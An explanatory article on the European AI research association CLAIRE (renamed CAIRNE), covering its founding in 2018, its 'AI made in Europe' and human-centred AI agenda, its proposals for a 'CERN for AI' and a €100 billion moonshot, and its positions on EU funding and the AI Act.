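# CLAIRE and "AI made in Europe": the case for a distinct European path in artificial intelligence

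## How CLAIRE began and what "AI made in Europe" means

The Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe is a non-profit association of artificial intelligence (AI) research groups. Holger Hoos, Morten Irgens and Philipp Slusallek launched it in June 2018 under the acronym CLAIRE, which changed to CAIRNE in October 2024. The founders held that Europe should develop its own AI, shaped by European values and as good as any from the United States or China. They also wanted public money for a large shared research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

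The association is a network and a lobby, and it neither builds nor sells AI. According to CLAIRE's *About*, it represents its members' interests in the media and at events, helps research groups in different countries work together, and takes part in EU-funded projects. Most of what it wants depends on decisions by governments and the EU.

### Spring 2018

Other governments had acted on AI before CLAIRE was launched. *A European Vision for AI*, the document with which Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek launched CLAIRE, pointed to a 2016 American government plan that came on top of huge private investment. In 2017 Canada began to invest heavily, mostly in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. That year China adopted a plan to achieve supremacy in AI by 2030.

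On 10 April 2018, 25 European countries, including the United Kingdom and Norway, responded by signing a declaration of cooperation on AI. Romania, Greece, Cyprus and Croatia had joined by July, according to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), so every EU member state of the time was taking part. Verfassungsblog's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018) described the declaration as an informal agreement. In the Commission's notice, the signatories agree to strengthen research centres and look for synergies between their funding schemes, but the notice includes no sum of money. Hoos and colleagues read the declaration generously, as a pledge to increase national research funding.

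The European Commission's policy paper *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), published on 25 April, set out a first EU strategy and its funding. The law firm Covington (2018) summarised the offer as €1.5 billion of EU investment by 2020, meant to attract at least €500 million from private investors. The wider objective was €20 billion of public and private money by 2020. Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* reported that the Commission also conceded that the EU was behind China and the United States.

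One day before the Commission's paper, a group of researchers in machine learning (the branch of AI in which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules) had published an open letter proposing a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, with the working title ELLIS (2018). The signatories complained that many of the top laboratories were in North America and that US companies were continuously trying to hire the best people still in Europe. They wanted an intergovernmental institute with laboratories at the strongest European sites, each with around €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget that would rise to €30 million within ten years. CLAIRE's founders have always acknowledged that the ELLIS letter inspired theirs, and that the declaration and the Commission's paper prompted it.

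### From a letter to an association

CLAIRE went public on 18 June 2018. Hoos was professor of machine learning at Leiden University, Irgens vice-rector of Oslo Metropolitan University, and Slusallek a scientific director at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Sources differ on how many people signed at the start. DFKI's *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action* gives 600, while other accounts give "over 550". In CLAIRE's *Updates*, the first-anniversary entry lists 600 supporters at the launch, but the second-anniversary entry lists 1,680. The higher figure probably belongs to a later date, since according to the first entry the total passed 1,000 only "shortly thereafter".

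The signatories were senior people. DFKI counted 102 fellows of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) among them, and an average h-index above 45 for the first 150. (A researcher with an h-index of 45 has 45 papers with at least 45 citations each.)

In December 2018 the founders began enrolling research groups as well as individuals. Within a week, CLAIRE reported 117 groups from 19 countries. The later figures come from the association's own updates, except for the last row, which comes from an undated CAIRNE page.

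| Date | Member groups | People they employ | Individual supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 117 | over 3,000 | not given |
| February 2019 | over 250 | over 7,500 | over 2,700 |
| June 2019 | 284 | over 16,000 | over 3,000 |
| December 2019 | 341 | over 20,000 | 3,300 |
| June 2020 | 375 | over 21,000 | over 3,500 |
| Under the name CAIRNE | over 500 | over 27,000 | over 4,000 |

Most of the growth in individual support came in the first year. Groups kept joining for longer, and ZHAW, the Zurich university of applied sciences that hosts the Swiss office, put their number at more than 470 on the fifth anniversary in 2023. Between February and June 2019 the number of groups rose by about an eighth but the number of people they employed more than doubled, so either some very large institutes joined or the counting method changed. The signatures cannot support CAIRNE's claim that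 its supporters represent "the vast majority of Europe's AI community", because its member groups employ almost seven times as many people as have signed.

Nine governments also wrote letters of support. Italy wrote first, in November 2018, and Belgium, Czechia, Slovakia, Luxembourg, Spain, Finland, Greece and the Netherlands had followed by October 2019. CLAIRE saw the letters as a step towards national funding, but the nine did not include France or Germany, the two countries whose money would have mattered most.

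For its first year and a half, CLAIRE had no legal form. It became an international non-profit association under Belgian law on 31 January 2020, and a royal decree confirmed this on 25 May. It was small for the size of its network, with 15 support staff in seven offices in June 2020 and a little over €800,000 in sponsorship for that year, some of it in kind.

After five years of undisputed use of the acronym "CLAIRE", the association faced what it calls a legal challenge, as someone else held a trademark on the name. On its lawyers' advice, it changed the acronym to CAIRNE, pronounced "kern", and kept its full name. L3S, a German research centre and member of the association, dates the change to 1 October 2024.

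### Three demands

Hoos and colleagues asked for European AI research that is among the best in the world, covers "all of AI and all of Europe", and focuses strongly on human-centred AI.

They gave an economic reason for the first demand. Europe needed excellent research to deal with its own problems and secure markets, but it invested too little and was losing researchers to universities and companies elsewhere. They also thought Europe was starting from a good position. Frank van Harmelen, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and an early supporter, made the same point in *Toward a vibrant and exciting AI scene* (Riksen, 2018), citing a study by the publisher Elsevier that found Europe's research output was larger than that of China or the United States. The worry was what would happen to this lead without money. Hoos did not want a race. He said in the same interview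 that copying American or Chinese efforts would waste resources, and that Europe should go for "a distinct European flavour" and concentrate on what it does well. That is hard to reconcile with being "among the best in the world" unless the flavour is part of being best, and much of CLAIRE's later case depends on that assumption.

The founders argued for "all of Europe" because they believed that talent was already the scarce factor and that a European effort had to find and train it across the whole continent. Hoos told Riksen that he did not want a new elite institute that would draw good people away from their own countries. CLAIRE's plan therefore gave its central facility, the hub, visitors and support staff but no permanent researchers.

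CLAIRE's focus on "all of AI" set it apart from ELLIS. The founders listed machine learning as one field among many, including automated reasoning, search and optimisation, planning, robotics and computer vision. They expected future applications to combine several of these techniques. They also thought that people would trust AI only if it could explain itself, and that learning from data alone would not make this possible. In CLAIRE's *Quotes*, Luc De Raedt of KU Leuven calls it an illusion that deep learning will solve all of AI, since intelligent machines must reason as well as learn. He compares a narrow focus on deep learning to hoping that the invention of rubber tyres would lead to better engines.

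The ELLIS signatories disagreed. In a note added to their letter after talks with CLAIRE, they called the two proposals complementary and promised to endorse CLAIRE's, but insisted on keeping to learning-based methods, which they called "the engine of the ongoing revolution" and thought offered the best chance of approaching human-level general intelligence. When the ELLIS society was founded that December at a machine-learning conference in Montreal (ELLIS, 2018), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked at Google and the University of Toronto, advised Europe to "focus its major AI investments on deep learning".

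Later developments supported ELLIS's position on the technical question. The language models that have dominated AI since late 2022 are deep neural networks, and they acquired their ability to reason largely through more training. Few of CLAIRE's supporters seem to have expected this. Their argument about explanation has held up better, because it is still hard to tell why a large network gave a particular answer.

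### Human-centred AI and the European label

The third demand arose from concerns that AI may increase bias and inequity, make manipulation easier, invade privacy and destroy jobs. Hoos and colleagues wanted research and deployment to augment people's abilities rather than replace them, compensate for human bias and limitations, and protect the human and ethical values that matter most to European societies. CLAIRE's *FAQ* adds that human-centred AI is transparent, explainable, fair and socially compatible, and that its developers think beforehand about the disruption it can cause. The definition combines a purpose, helping people rather than replacing them, with properties that an engineer might try to test for.

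"AI made in Europe" links this idea to a place of origin. The phrase does not appear in the vision document, where the founders hoped for a "trademark" for high-quality research that would bring the kind of recognition CERN's name gives physicists. Irgens used the phrase more broadly at the launch. He said European industry was going to deploy AI in any case, and the question was whether it would be technology from elsewhere or AI "made in Europe", based on values such as transparency and fairness. CLAIRE then included worldwide recognition of the label among its aims in a short summary of its plans. The label can therefore refer to good research from European laboratories or to finished technology that European companies and hospitals use. An association of research groups can do a lot to support the research, but the technology needs companies, computing power and customers.

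Another reason for the label, according to the FAQ, is that dependence on AI from elsewhere would bring economic disadvantages, less transparency and technology that fits European values poorly. Reducing dependence on non-European technology has become part of the mission in the current wording of CAIRNE's *A European Vision for AI*.

According to CLAIRE, whose account is the only detailed one, the human-centred focus hindered cooperation with ELLIS in 2019. The two groups were negotiating a joint bid for EU money to build networks of AI research centres. CLAIRE wanted a highly visible focus on human-centred, trustworthy AI, which the ELLIS negotiators appeared not to want. It also wanted a say in who would coordinate the project, but they would not accept its candidate. Under a fallback plan, ELLIS would have run one part of CLAIRE's project, but ELLIS withdrew it in September and the groups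 submitted separate bids. By December CLAIRE was noting with approval that ELLIS seemed to have adopted the human-centred theme. In 2020 the Commission chose five projects, which shared €50 million. Members of CLAIRE coordinated four, and ELLIS led the fifth.

### The seven requirements

"Trustworthy AI" has a more official definition. In June 2018 the Commission had appointed a group of independent experts, as euRobotics' *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) published by the European Commission* recounts, and on 8 April 2019 the group presented its guidelines. AI is trustworthy, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), if it is lawful, ethical and robust. The experts turned this into seven requirements:

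1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about the system, supervise it and step in.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system works reliably, resists attacks and has a fallback when something fails.
3. Privacy and data governance: those who run the system protect personal data and control its quality and who has access to it.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and its operators can trace and explain its decisions.
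5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, and people of all ages and abilities can use it.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, democracy and the environment.
7. Accountability: somebody answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people whom it harms can seek redress.

Much of this overlaps with CLAIRE's idea of human-centred AI, but CLAIRE also holds that AI should augment people rather than replace them. A system that took over an entire occupation could in principle meet all seven requirements and still fail that test.

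CLAIRE had a limited role in the guidelines. Six of its key supporters belonged to the expert group when it first met on 27 June 2018, and by February 2019 there were ten, among them Francesca Rossi of IBM. These members were experts who had also signed CLAIRE's letter. CLAIRE called them its "representation" in the group, although the Commission had not asked the association to send delegates. CLAIRE's formal contribution was a response to the first draft, which nine of its specialists in ethics, law and social questions prepared in early 2019. The consultation drew more than 500 comments.

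### The manifesto

The vision document's proposal for an "AI manifesto" went further than anything in the guidelines. Hoos and colleagues wanted AI scientists to issue a text like the 1955 Russell-Einstein manifesto, in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned of nuclear war. The AI manifesto would set limits for responsible use, anticipate the consequences of both specialised AI systems and general, human-level AI, and define how to assess, quantitatively and otherwise, whether a system stays within those limits. The founders thought European researchers had a responsibility to lead this effort.

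It seems that nobody ever wrote the manifesto. CLAIRE's updates from June 2018 to October 2021 cover new offices, government letters, workshops and many responses to the Commission, but they do not mention a manifesto, and none appears among the titles in CLAIRE's *Press Releases* between June 2020 and April 2024. The expert group did part of the work. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* notes that the group's guidelines end with an assessment list for developers and users of AI. CLAIRE's updates record no substitute for the part about human-level AI.

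## The proposed "CERN for AI" and what Europe has built instead

The idea of a shared research centre outlasted the manifesto. CLAIRE's founders proposed the centre in 2018 and estimated its cost in 2023. By early 2026 their own design had changed a good deal, and they were accusing the European Commission of using the name "CERN for AI" for things that had little in common with CERN.

### The 2018 design

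Hoos and colleagues started from a network of new and existing research laboratories. Leading researchers in the network would agree on the fundamental questions in AI, compare the most promising approaches and organise joint work on them. Some of the laboratories would become "Centres of Excellence in AI", which would serve as regional or national bases for the groups around them and support start-ups and companies that wanted to use the research. Scientists at these centres would hold second appointments and spend part of their time elsewhere in the network.

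The founders put the hub at the centre of the network. It would have a large data and computer centre, robotics and usability laboratories, and test sites for self-driving transport, farming and automated experiments. Programmers, interface specialists and hardware technicians would staff it, and researchers across Europe could use its store of datasets. Scientists would only visit, for example on sabbatical, to work together on equipment they could not find at home. The founders compared this to Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists meet for seminars, but with longer stays.

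The founders had ruled out permanent researchers at the hub so that talent would stay in the member countries, but this also limited what the hub could do. Hoos and colleagues wanted infrastructure for research on the scale of large private companies. Those companies keep stable teams working on one system for years, which would have been hard to do with a changing group of visitors.

The founders modelled CLAIRE on the way CERN's laboratories work, with physicists in many countries choosing the questions together and sharing a central facility. But CLAIRE would be more distributed than CERN, because AI relied less on a single experimental facility, and it would work much more closely with industry so that companies could use new results quickly. The founders deliberately left its organisation and financing open.

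### The moonshot

Five years later the founders were much less patient. In October 2023, in *Europe needs a CERN for artificial intelligence*, Hoos and Irgens attributed Europe's weak position to "a lack of scale and focus". They argued that the Commission returned its money to the member states through many modest investments and coordinated little with national programmes, while American companies concentrated people, computers and data on a few clear objectives. They used "AI made in Europe" here to mean the Commission's 2020 strategy, which they judged had produced nothing of global significance.

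*Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 November 2023 by CLAIRE and euRobotics, the European association of robotics researchers and companies, gave the price. It called for European citizens, industries and public bodies to have trustworthy European alternatives to foreign generative AI systems such as ChatGPT by the end of the decade. "Trustworthy" meant meeting the EU experts' seven requirements, and the two associations thought this mattered most where AI acts in the physical world, as in robots.

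A "CERN for AI" would run the effort from a hub with a network of competence centres around it. Researchers would still visit the hub for a fixed time and then go home. The hub would now also have experts who could use the machines as well as maintain them, which goes somewhat beyond the support staff proposed in 2018.

CLAIRE and euRobotics estimated the cost at roughly €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029. EU member states and associated countries, including the United Kingdom, would pay, and Canada, Japan and possibly the United States could join. Spread over six years, that is about €16.7 billion a year, which the associations compared with some familiar budgets:

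- about 10% of the EU's annual budget
- 12 times CERN's
- 73% of NASA's

CLAIRE and euRobotics also put the Apollo programme at €240 billion after inflation, so their €100 billion moonshot would have cost a little over 40% as much. The comparison with CERN is the least favourable to the proposal, since the same sum would fund CERN for about 72 years. They did not break the total down into computers, salaries and buildings, so a finance ministry had no way to check whether it was the right amount.

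The campaign still had some success. *Towards a European large-scale initiative on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reported that several other associations supported the moonshot. Rüland's *How to lobby for large international science projects* describes how the founders won over members of the European Parliament, wrote opinion pieces and organised events until the idea reached Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. She proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN". In February 2025 she told a summit in Paris that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", although others had used the phrase since 2018.

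### Six attributes of CERN

CAIRNE answered with a report in December 2025, on which Hoos and Irgens based a viewpoint for the news service Science|Business. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarised the viewpoint on 6 February. In it they name six attributes that they believe made CERN succeed:

1. Legal basis: CERN is an intergovernmental organisation under an international treaty, which gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
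2. Independence: neither industry nor any single country or organisation, such as the Commission, controls it directly, and it takes only public money.
3. Governance: each member country appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body.
4. Funding: the money is substantial, stable and long-term, because the treaty binds the members.
5. Concentration: talent, funding and infrastructure are in one place, in sufficient quantity for very hard technical problems.
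6. Circulation: scientists come from all over Europe for shorter or longer periods and take what they have learned home.

People outside CAIRNE have made some of the same points. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that CERN's convention and direct government contributions insulate it from political pressure. In Bologna, a group of scientists called for a compact European AI research centre that would be public and independent. The signatories include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, according to Tremolada's report in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

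The list is hard to reconcile with the 2018 plan. The founders then thought AI needed a single facility less than physics did, but the list includes physical concentration among the six things that made CERN work. They had also promised closer ties with industry than CERN has, but now they stress public funding and independence from companies. The change on industry is smaller than it looks, because a laboratory can work with companies without taking their money or giving them votes. In 2025, Rüland still counted close links to industry among the features of CAIRNE's design.

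The move towards one location is a reversal. Hoos and Irgens do not explain it in the viewpoint, but their 2023 article suggests a reason, since by then they attributed the American breakthroughs to "sheer scale". The idea of visitors who return home has survived better than any other part of the original design.

### What the EU has set up

Hoos and Irgens considered two EU initiatives and found no "CERN model" in either. The first was the AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that the EU, member states and companies finance together. The Commission compared them to CERN when it announced them in February 2025. Experts welcomed the announcement as a step in the right direction, but some doubted that it was enough for Europe to lead in AI (Hogan, 2025, *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step*).

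Bidding for seven AI gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reported for the Associated Press that the EU was offering €10 billion and hoped for another €20 billion from private investors. Each site should have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, which would make it about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, was less enthusiastic, noting that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would be American.

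The Commission launched the second initiative, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), on 3 November 2025, after its scientific advisers had proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" in March 2024. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) describes a "virtual institute" with €107 million for its pilot phase. RAISE consists mostly of research grants, including a €30 million call for large AI models in fields such as materials science and climate change, according to Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception*. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* reports a further €600 million to give scientists access to the gigafactories, so RAISE's computing depends heavily on sites that companies have yet to build.

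RAISE was still a pilot in June 2026, when the Commission was looking for scientists to advise it, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). RAISE gained a hub in October, but it has little in common with CLAIRE's. EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes it as a gateway through which researchers can find information, projects and each other.

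On 2 December 2026, ten months after the viewpoint, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the Commission in launching a third initiative, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), at a technology summit in Paris. The French presidency's communiqué, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes plans for an open, non-profit research laboratory for work that is too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities. It is to start with more than €1 billion. Private founders, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, work should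 begin in the second quarter of 2027.

None of the three has all six attributes, but they fall short in different places.

| Attribute of CERN | AI gigafactories | RAISE | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | No: companies bid for contracts | No: a pilot that the Commission launched | No: a planned consortium under EU law, which seven governments initiated |
| Independent, public money only | No: private investors would supply two-thirds | Partly: public money, but through Commission programmes | No: private founders supply €800 million |
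| A scientific and a political delegate from each country | No | No: a board of scientists advises | Unclear at launch |
| Substantial, stable, long-term funding | Partly: large if the money arrives, but no treaty secures it | No: €107 million for a pilot | Partly: five years of private money and computing time |
| One physical place | No: seven sites | No: it links existing facilities | Partly: one laboratory, but computers in several countries |
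| Researchers come and return home | No: it offers computing, not research posts | Partly: it connects researchers who stay where they are | Unclear at launch |

A strict reading of the table would be unfair to the Commission, because CLAIRE's own 2018 plan had no treaty, fixed budget or single site and would also have failed several of these tests. Compared with that plan, RAISE looks like the network without the hub, and the gigafactories look like seven copies of the hub's computer centre without its scientists.

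EFAI comes closest to the coalition of willing countries that Hoos and Irgens asked for at the end of their viewpoint. The main obstacle is its funding. If the €800 million is part of the total of just over €1 billion, as the wording suggests, private founders are paying for most of EFAI, which CAIRNE's second attribute rules out.

It is also small. About 11,400 chips running nonstop for a year would deliver 100 million GPU hours. That is about a ninth of the minimum number of chips for one gigafactory, though the comparison is rough because an hour on a new chip is worth several on an old one. The €1 billion is about one per cent of the moonshot's €100 billion.

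The two sums were meant for different things, though. The moonshot was supposed to match the systems that American companies were already selling, which is expensive. EFAI's founders want to look "beyond large language models" for the next breakthrough, and a much smaller laboratory could in principle find a new method. Turning that method into a product would still require funding.

### Should taxpayers pay for it?

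In *Why an artificial intelligence moonshot for Europe is a bad idea*, the economist Wim Naudé argues that Europe should not attempt any of this at the moonshot's scale. He first objects that CLAIRE and euRobotics represent people who would receive much of the money, and that they asked for it without a cost-benefit analysis. He is right on both counts. Their self-interest is a good reason to want that analysis, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

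He also criticises the precedents. CERN costs about €1 billion a year by his figures, and Germany has called its plan for a €17 billion collider unaffordable, so he sees little hope of raising €100 billion for AI. He argues that Airbus-style subsidies would break world trade rules and provoke the United States. His argument about Apollo is weaker. He compares the AI moonshot's 10% of the EU budget with Apollo's 4.4% of the US federal budget, but national governments, whose budgets are much larger than the EU's, were supposed to pay for the AI moonshot.

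When Naudé wrote, generative AI had been on the market for about eighteen months, and he doubted that it was worth having. He quoted a Goldman Sachs analyst who had found no truly transformative application, and the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would automate less than 5% of tasks within a decade. After two years of rapid progress, the analyst's verdict is out of date, and hardly anyone in the European debate now argues that the technology is unimportant.

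Naudé's point about the target has held up better. Everyone could see when Apollo had succeeded, but "trustworthy" is hard to define, and he feared a bottomless pit like the American war on cancer that began in 1971. CLAIRE and euRobotics had said that a moonshot should be "easily assessed as complete". Their own does not meet that standard, because the seven requirements include no pass mark and the associations did not say how good a European alternative had to be or how many people had to use it.

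The most important disagreement is about trade. Naudé argues that Europe has no comparative advantage in AI products and, as with coffee, does not need to produce its own. It can import AI and set strict rules for it, as it does for food and medicines. CLAIRE and euRobotics would answer that AI reaches into health care, education and policing, where dependence on a foreign supplier gives that supplier power. Events have strengthened their case. According to McNeil, European leaders now worry that others could "weaponise" such dependence. A Commission report of June 2026 found that the EU's five largest cloud providers were all American and warned of risks to data and to the continuity of services. Cloud providers are also harder to replace than coffee suppliers, because a country cannot move its hospitals to a different cloud in a week.

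This supports having some European supply, but it does not show that €100 billion is the right price or that a research centre is the right way to get it. A gigafactory full of American chips would also only partly reduce the dependence.

### Does AI need a single site?

Particle physicists share CERN because no country can afford its own giant collider. Critics whom Rüland interviewed said the comparison fails for AI because its computing power does not have to be in one place. They included members of ELLIS, the machine-learning network that had proposed its own institute in 2018. ELLIS preferred a networked organisation like the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. It also had a practical reason to resist, since the two plans competed for limited EU money for AI. Rüland notes the irony that supporters of the molecular biology laboratory had once promoted it as a CERN for biology.

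The critics are largely right that the computers don't need to be at a single site. A researcher in Tallinn can use a computer in Spain, and CLAIRE's founders conceded as much in 2018. Training the largest models favours very big clusters, but several countries can each host one. The remaining argument for a single site is that people may work better together if they meet every day.

*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), another Brussels think tank, separates the two, proposing one hub for talent and between one and five others for computing. CFG has since applied the same thinking to RAISE. *The RAISE trilemma* warns that without focus the institute could become "everything and nothing at once". It recommends a central hub for basic research with a distributed network of programmes, which is close to what CLAIRE first proposed.

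### A faster design with private money

CFG's full plan differs from CAIRNE's mainly in who pays and who decides. *Building CERN for AI*, which CFG published in early 2025, estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, or €10–12 billion a year, compared with the moonshot's €16.7 billion. About €25 billion of the three-year total would go into data centres. Most of the funding would come from the EU, member countries and private partners, who could invest from the start. The centre would also license its models and rent out spare computing power. The United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada could be founding members.

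Programme directors would fund outside teams for ambitious projects, as the American defence research agency DARPA does, while permanent in-house teams would do the more sensitive work. This differs clearly from CLAIRE's hub of visiting researchers. CFG would also appoint only political representatives to the governing board, arguing that AI is political anyway and that an appearance of neutrality would only invite hidden influence. The centre's leadership would have full control of daily decisions, and two expert boards would advise the governing board.

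CFG chose a joint undertaking as the legal form, an EU body in which public and private partners can share the costs. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. CFG thinks a treaty on CERN's model would take too long for such a fast-moving field. In *All sounds good except when you look*, Seifert counts almost four and a half years from the first proposal for CERN in December 1949 to full ratification. At that pace, a treaty process that began with CAIRNE's report in December 2025 would end in mid-2030, after the moonshot's money should have run out.

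A body that is set up quickly may still lack the staff it needs. CFG itself points out that EuroHPC had trouble recruiting and had only 36 staff by the end of 2023. A joint undertaking also ties the centre to the EU institutions and lets companies in, both of which CAIRNE wants to avoid.

CAIRNE's stronger argument concerns the centre's long-term funding. CFG puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so a centre with €25 billion of hardware would have to replace most of it soon after its initial funding ended. Because a collider lasts for decades, an AI centre needs a long-term commitment from governments even more than CERN did, and a treaty is the only proposed design that would bind them to one. If governments had begun negotiating when CLAIRE was launched in June 2018 and had followed CERN's timetable, they would have ratified the treaty at the end of 2022, around the time ChatGPT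 was released.

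## What CLAIRE said about the AI Act and about funding

While its research centre was still an idea, CLAIRE commented on the rules the Commission was writing for AI and the research projects it was funding. CLAIRE supported regulation in principle from the start. It was delighted with the spending in early 2020 but judged it a failure three years later.

### The White Paper of 2020

The Commission published its White Paper on AI, a plan open to public consultation, on 19 February 2020. CLAIRE welcomed the plan the next day, saying that it adopted all key parts of the association's 2018 vision, in the DFKI press release *CLAIRE, the world's largest network for artificial intelligence research*. The Commission wanted to invest in all areas of AI and all parts of Europe. It also called for a "lighthouse" centre that would attract talent from around the world, in which Slusallek recognised CLAIRE's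 hub.

Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at Delft University of Technology and one of CLAIRE's experts, agreed with the "risk-based approach", in which the rules get stricter as the possible harm grows. He also liked that the Commission had left room for the technology to change. Irgens was less satisfied and wanted more short-term action.

CLAIRE's full response in June largely endorsed the plan and made ten recommendations, listed in AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020). In the first, CLAIRE argued that Europe cannot lead in regulating AI unless it also leads in AI, so new rules must come with swift and substantial research funding. CLAIRE has repeated versions of this argument ever since.

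CLAIRE also recommended simpler ways of allocating research funds, a bigger role for entrepreneurs and private capital, and more use of AI in Europe's main industries. It wanted "AI made in Europe" to concentrate on "AI for Good" and "AI for All", with publicly funded research that could compete with large American and Chinese companies. It said the lighthouse centre needed large-scale computing and a politically neutral choice of site.

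CLAIRE also asked for ways to audit, inspect and certify AI systems, ten months before the Commission proposed a law. It never opposed regulation, but it worried about how the law would define AI, and recommended a definition based on behaviour that people consider intelligent in humans. It warned that an unusual definition could make both funding and regulation miss their target.

### The draft AI Act

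In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act and a revised coordinated plan, its programme for aligning AI policy and spending with the member states. CLAIRE replied in August and was much more critical than it had been a year earlier. It considered the Act's intention good but concluded that the draft would not bring the intended benefits and had "downsides of serious concern". Its summary mentions five major issues, twelve specific concerns and fourteen recommendations but does not list them.

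The feedback probably covered the definition of AI, since it built on the 2020 response and the draft did what CLAIRE had warned against. The draft defined AI by a list of techniques that included ordinary statistical and search methods. The Guild, an association of research universities, complained that this could cover technologies that are not AI. It also feared that groups with vested interests would dominate the negotiations unless lawmakers listened to universities. The final Act replaces the list with a test of whether a system infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. This is closer to what CLAIRE wanted, although courts would have found CLAIRE's own test, resemblance to human intelligence, hard to apply.

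CLAIRE found the goals of the coordinated plan achievable, but not with the funding and programmes that the Commission had in mind. The plan, published fourteen months after the White Paper, also changed the lighthouse from the hub that CLAIRE thought it had won into a network. FCAI (2021), Finland's national flagship for AI research, praised the Commission for concluding that a lighthouse could not be built on a centralised "CERN model", because centres of excellence depend partly on local expertise.

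The August 2021 feedback is the last response to the Act listed in CLAIRE's *Important Documents* (2023), which was last updated in November 2023. If CAIRNE has since taken a position on the Act's new deadlines or its rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT), it has not done so prominently.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed most rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules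 and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI inside regulated products.

### "Boost it or lose it"

By June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, CLAIRE had lost patience. Hoos and Irgens prepared its statement *AI made in Europe*, subtitled "boost it or lose it", for the association's fifth anniversary.

Hoos and Irgens argued that AI differs from electricity or the internet because it carries the values of its makers into hospitals, schools and public services. They warned that Europe was quickly becoming dependent on a few foreign companies for AI, and that this economic dependence would turn into geopolitical dependence. They expected the AI Act, which was still a draft, to protect people from harmful uses "at least to some measure", but the Act could not prevent this dependence because it would not supply Europe with models of its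 own.

CLAIRE said that investment in European AI had "mostly failed". It blamed "a plethora of relatively modest investments" and the mistaken belief that coordinating many small projects would produce a large effect. Generative AI made the problem worse because it needed unified computing infrastructure on a scale that neither governments nor companies in Europe had.

Hoos and Irgens compared the situation in AI with the race to sequence the human genome. A single company, Celera Genomics, had set out to do it for profit, but a large US-led public effort made sure the knowledge would be available to everyone. They wanted the same for AI, which they considered "too important to leave to industry alone".

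The comparison is weaker than it looks. Hoos and Irgens describe the public project as a response to Celera, but it began in 1990, eight years before the company existed. The public project therefore had a long head start, which Europe does not have in AI. Sequencing the genome was also a finite task whose result remains useful, whereas a language model can be out of date within a year and need new funding to replace it.

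Besides a CERN for AI, the statement contains four requests:

- long-term money for the research networks created since 2018, for example by extending the existing networks of centres of excellence
- immediate investment in language processing and generative AI, which existing programmes did not cover well
- grants for individual AI researchers from the European Research Council
- a focused strategy, with effective leadership on AI at the top of the Commission

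CLAIRE's members would receive much of this money. They already led most of those networks, so the first request would have extended their own grants. That request also fits poorly with the diagnosis, because the networks' own funding was thinly spread. CLAIRE reported that one network, TAILOR, linked 54 research centres in 20 countries. If TAILOR received an equal fifth of the €50 million that the Commission gave the five projects in 2020, each centre had an average of about €185,000 for the whole project. CLAIRE called the outcome a "fantastic success" at the time, although it saw the money as seed funding for something much larger.

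### Was the money too little, or too scattered?

CLAIRE's first estimate of the funding Europe needed was low by later standards. In December 2019 CLAIRE put its members' combined AI research budget at over €300 million a year and thought this was less than a third of what Europe needed to stay at the forefront. That implies roughly €1 billion a year for fundamental research, about CERN's annual cost.

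The Commission later planned to spend about €1 billion a year on AI from its research and digital programmes for 2021 to 2027. This was close to CLAIRE's original figure, though it also had to pay for applications. CLAIRE had reason to worry about the research budget, and in September 2020 it joined ELLIS and EurAI in an open letter against cuts. By November 2023 the moonshot required almost €17 billion a year. Much of the difference is due to generative AI, which made competing far more expensive than CLAIRE had expected in 2019.

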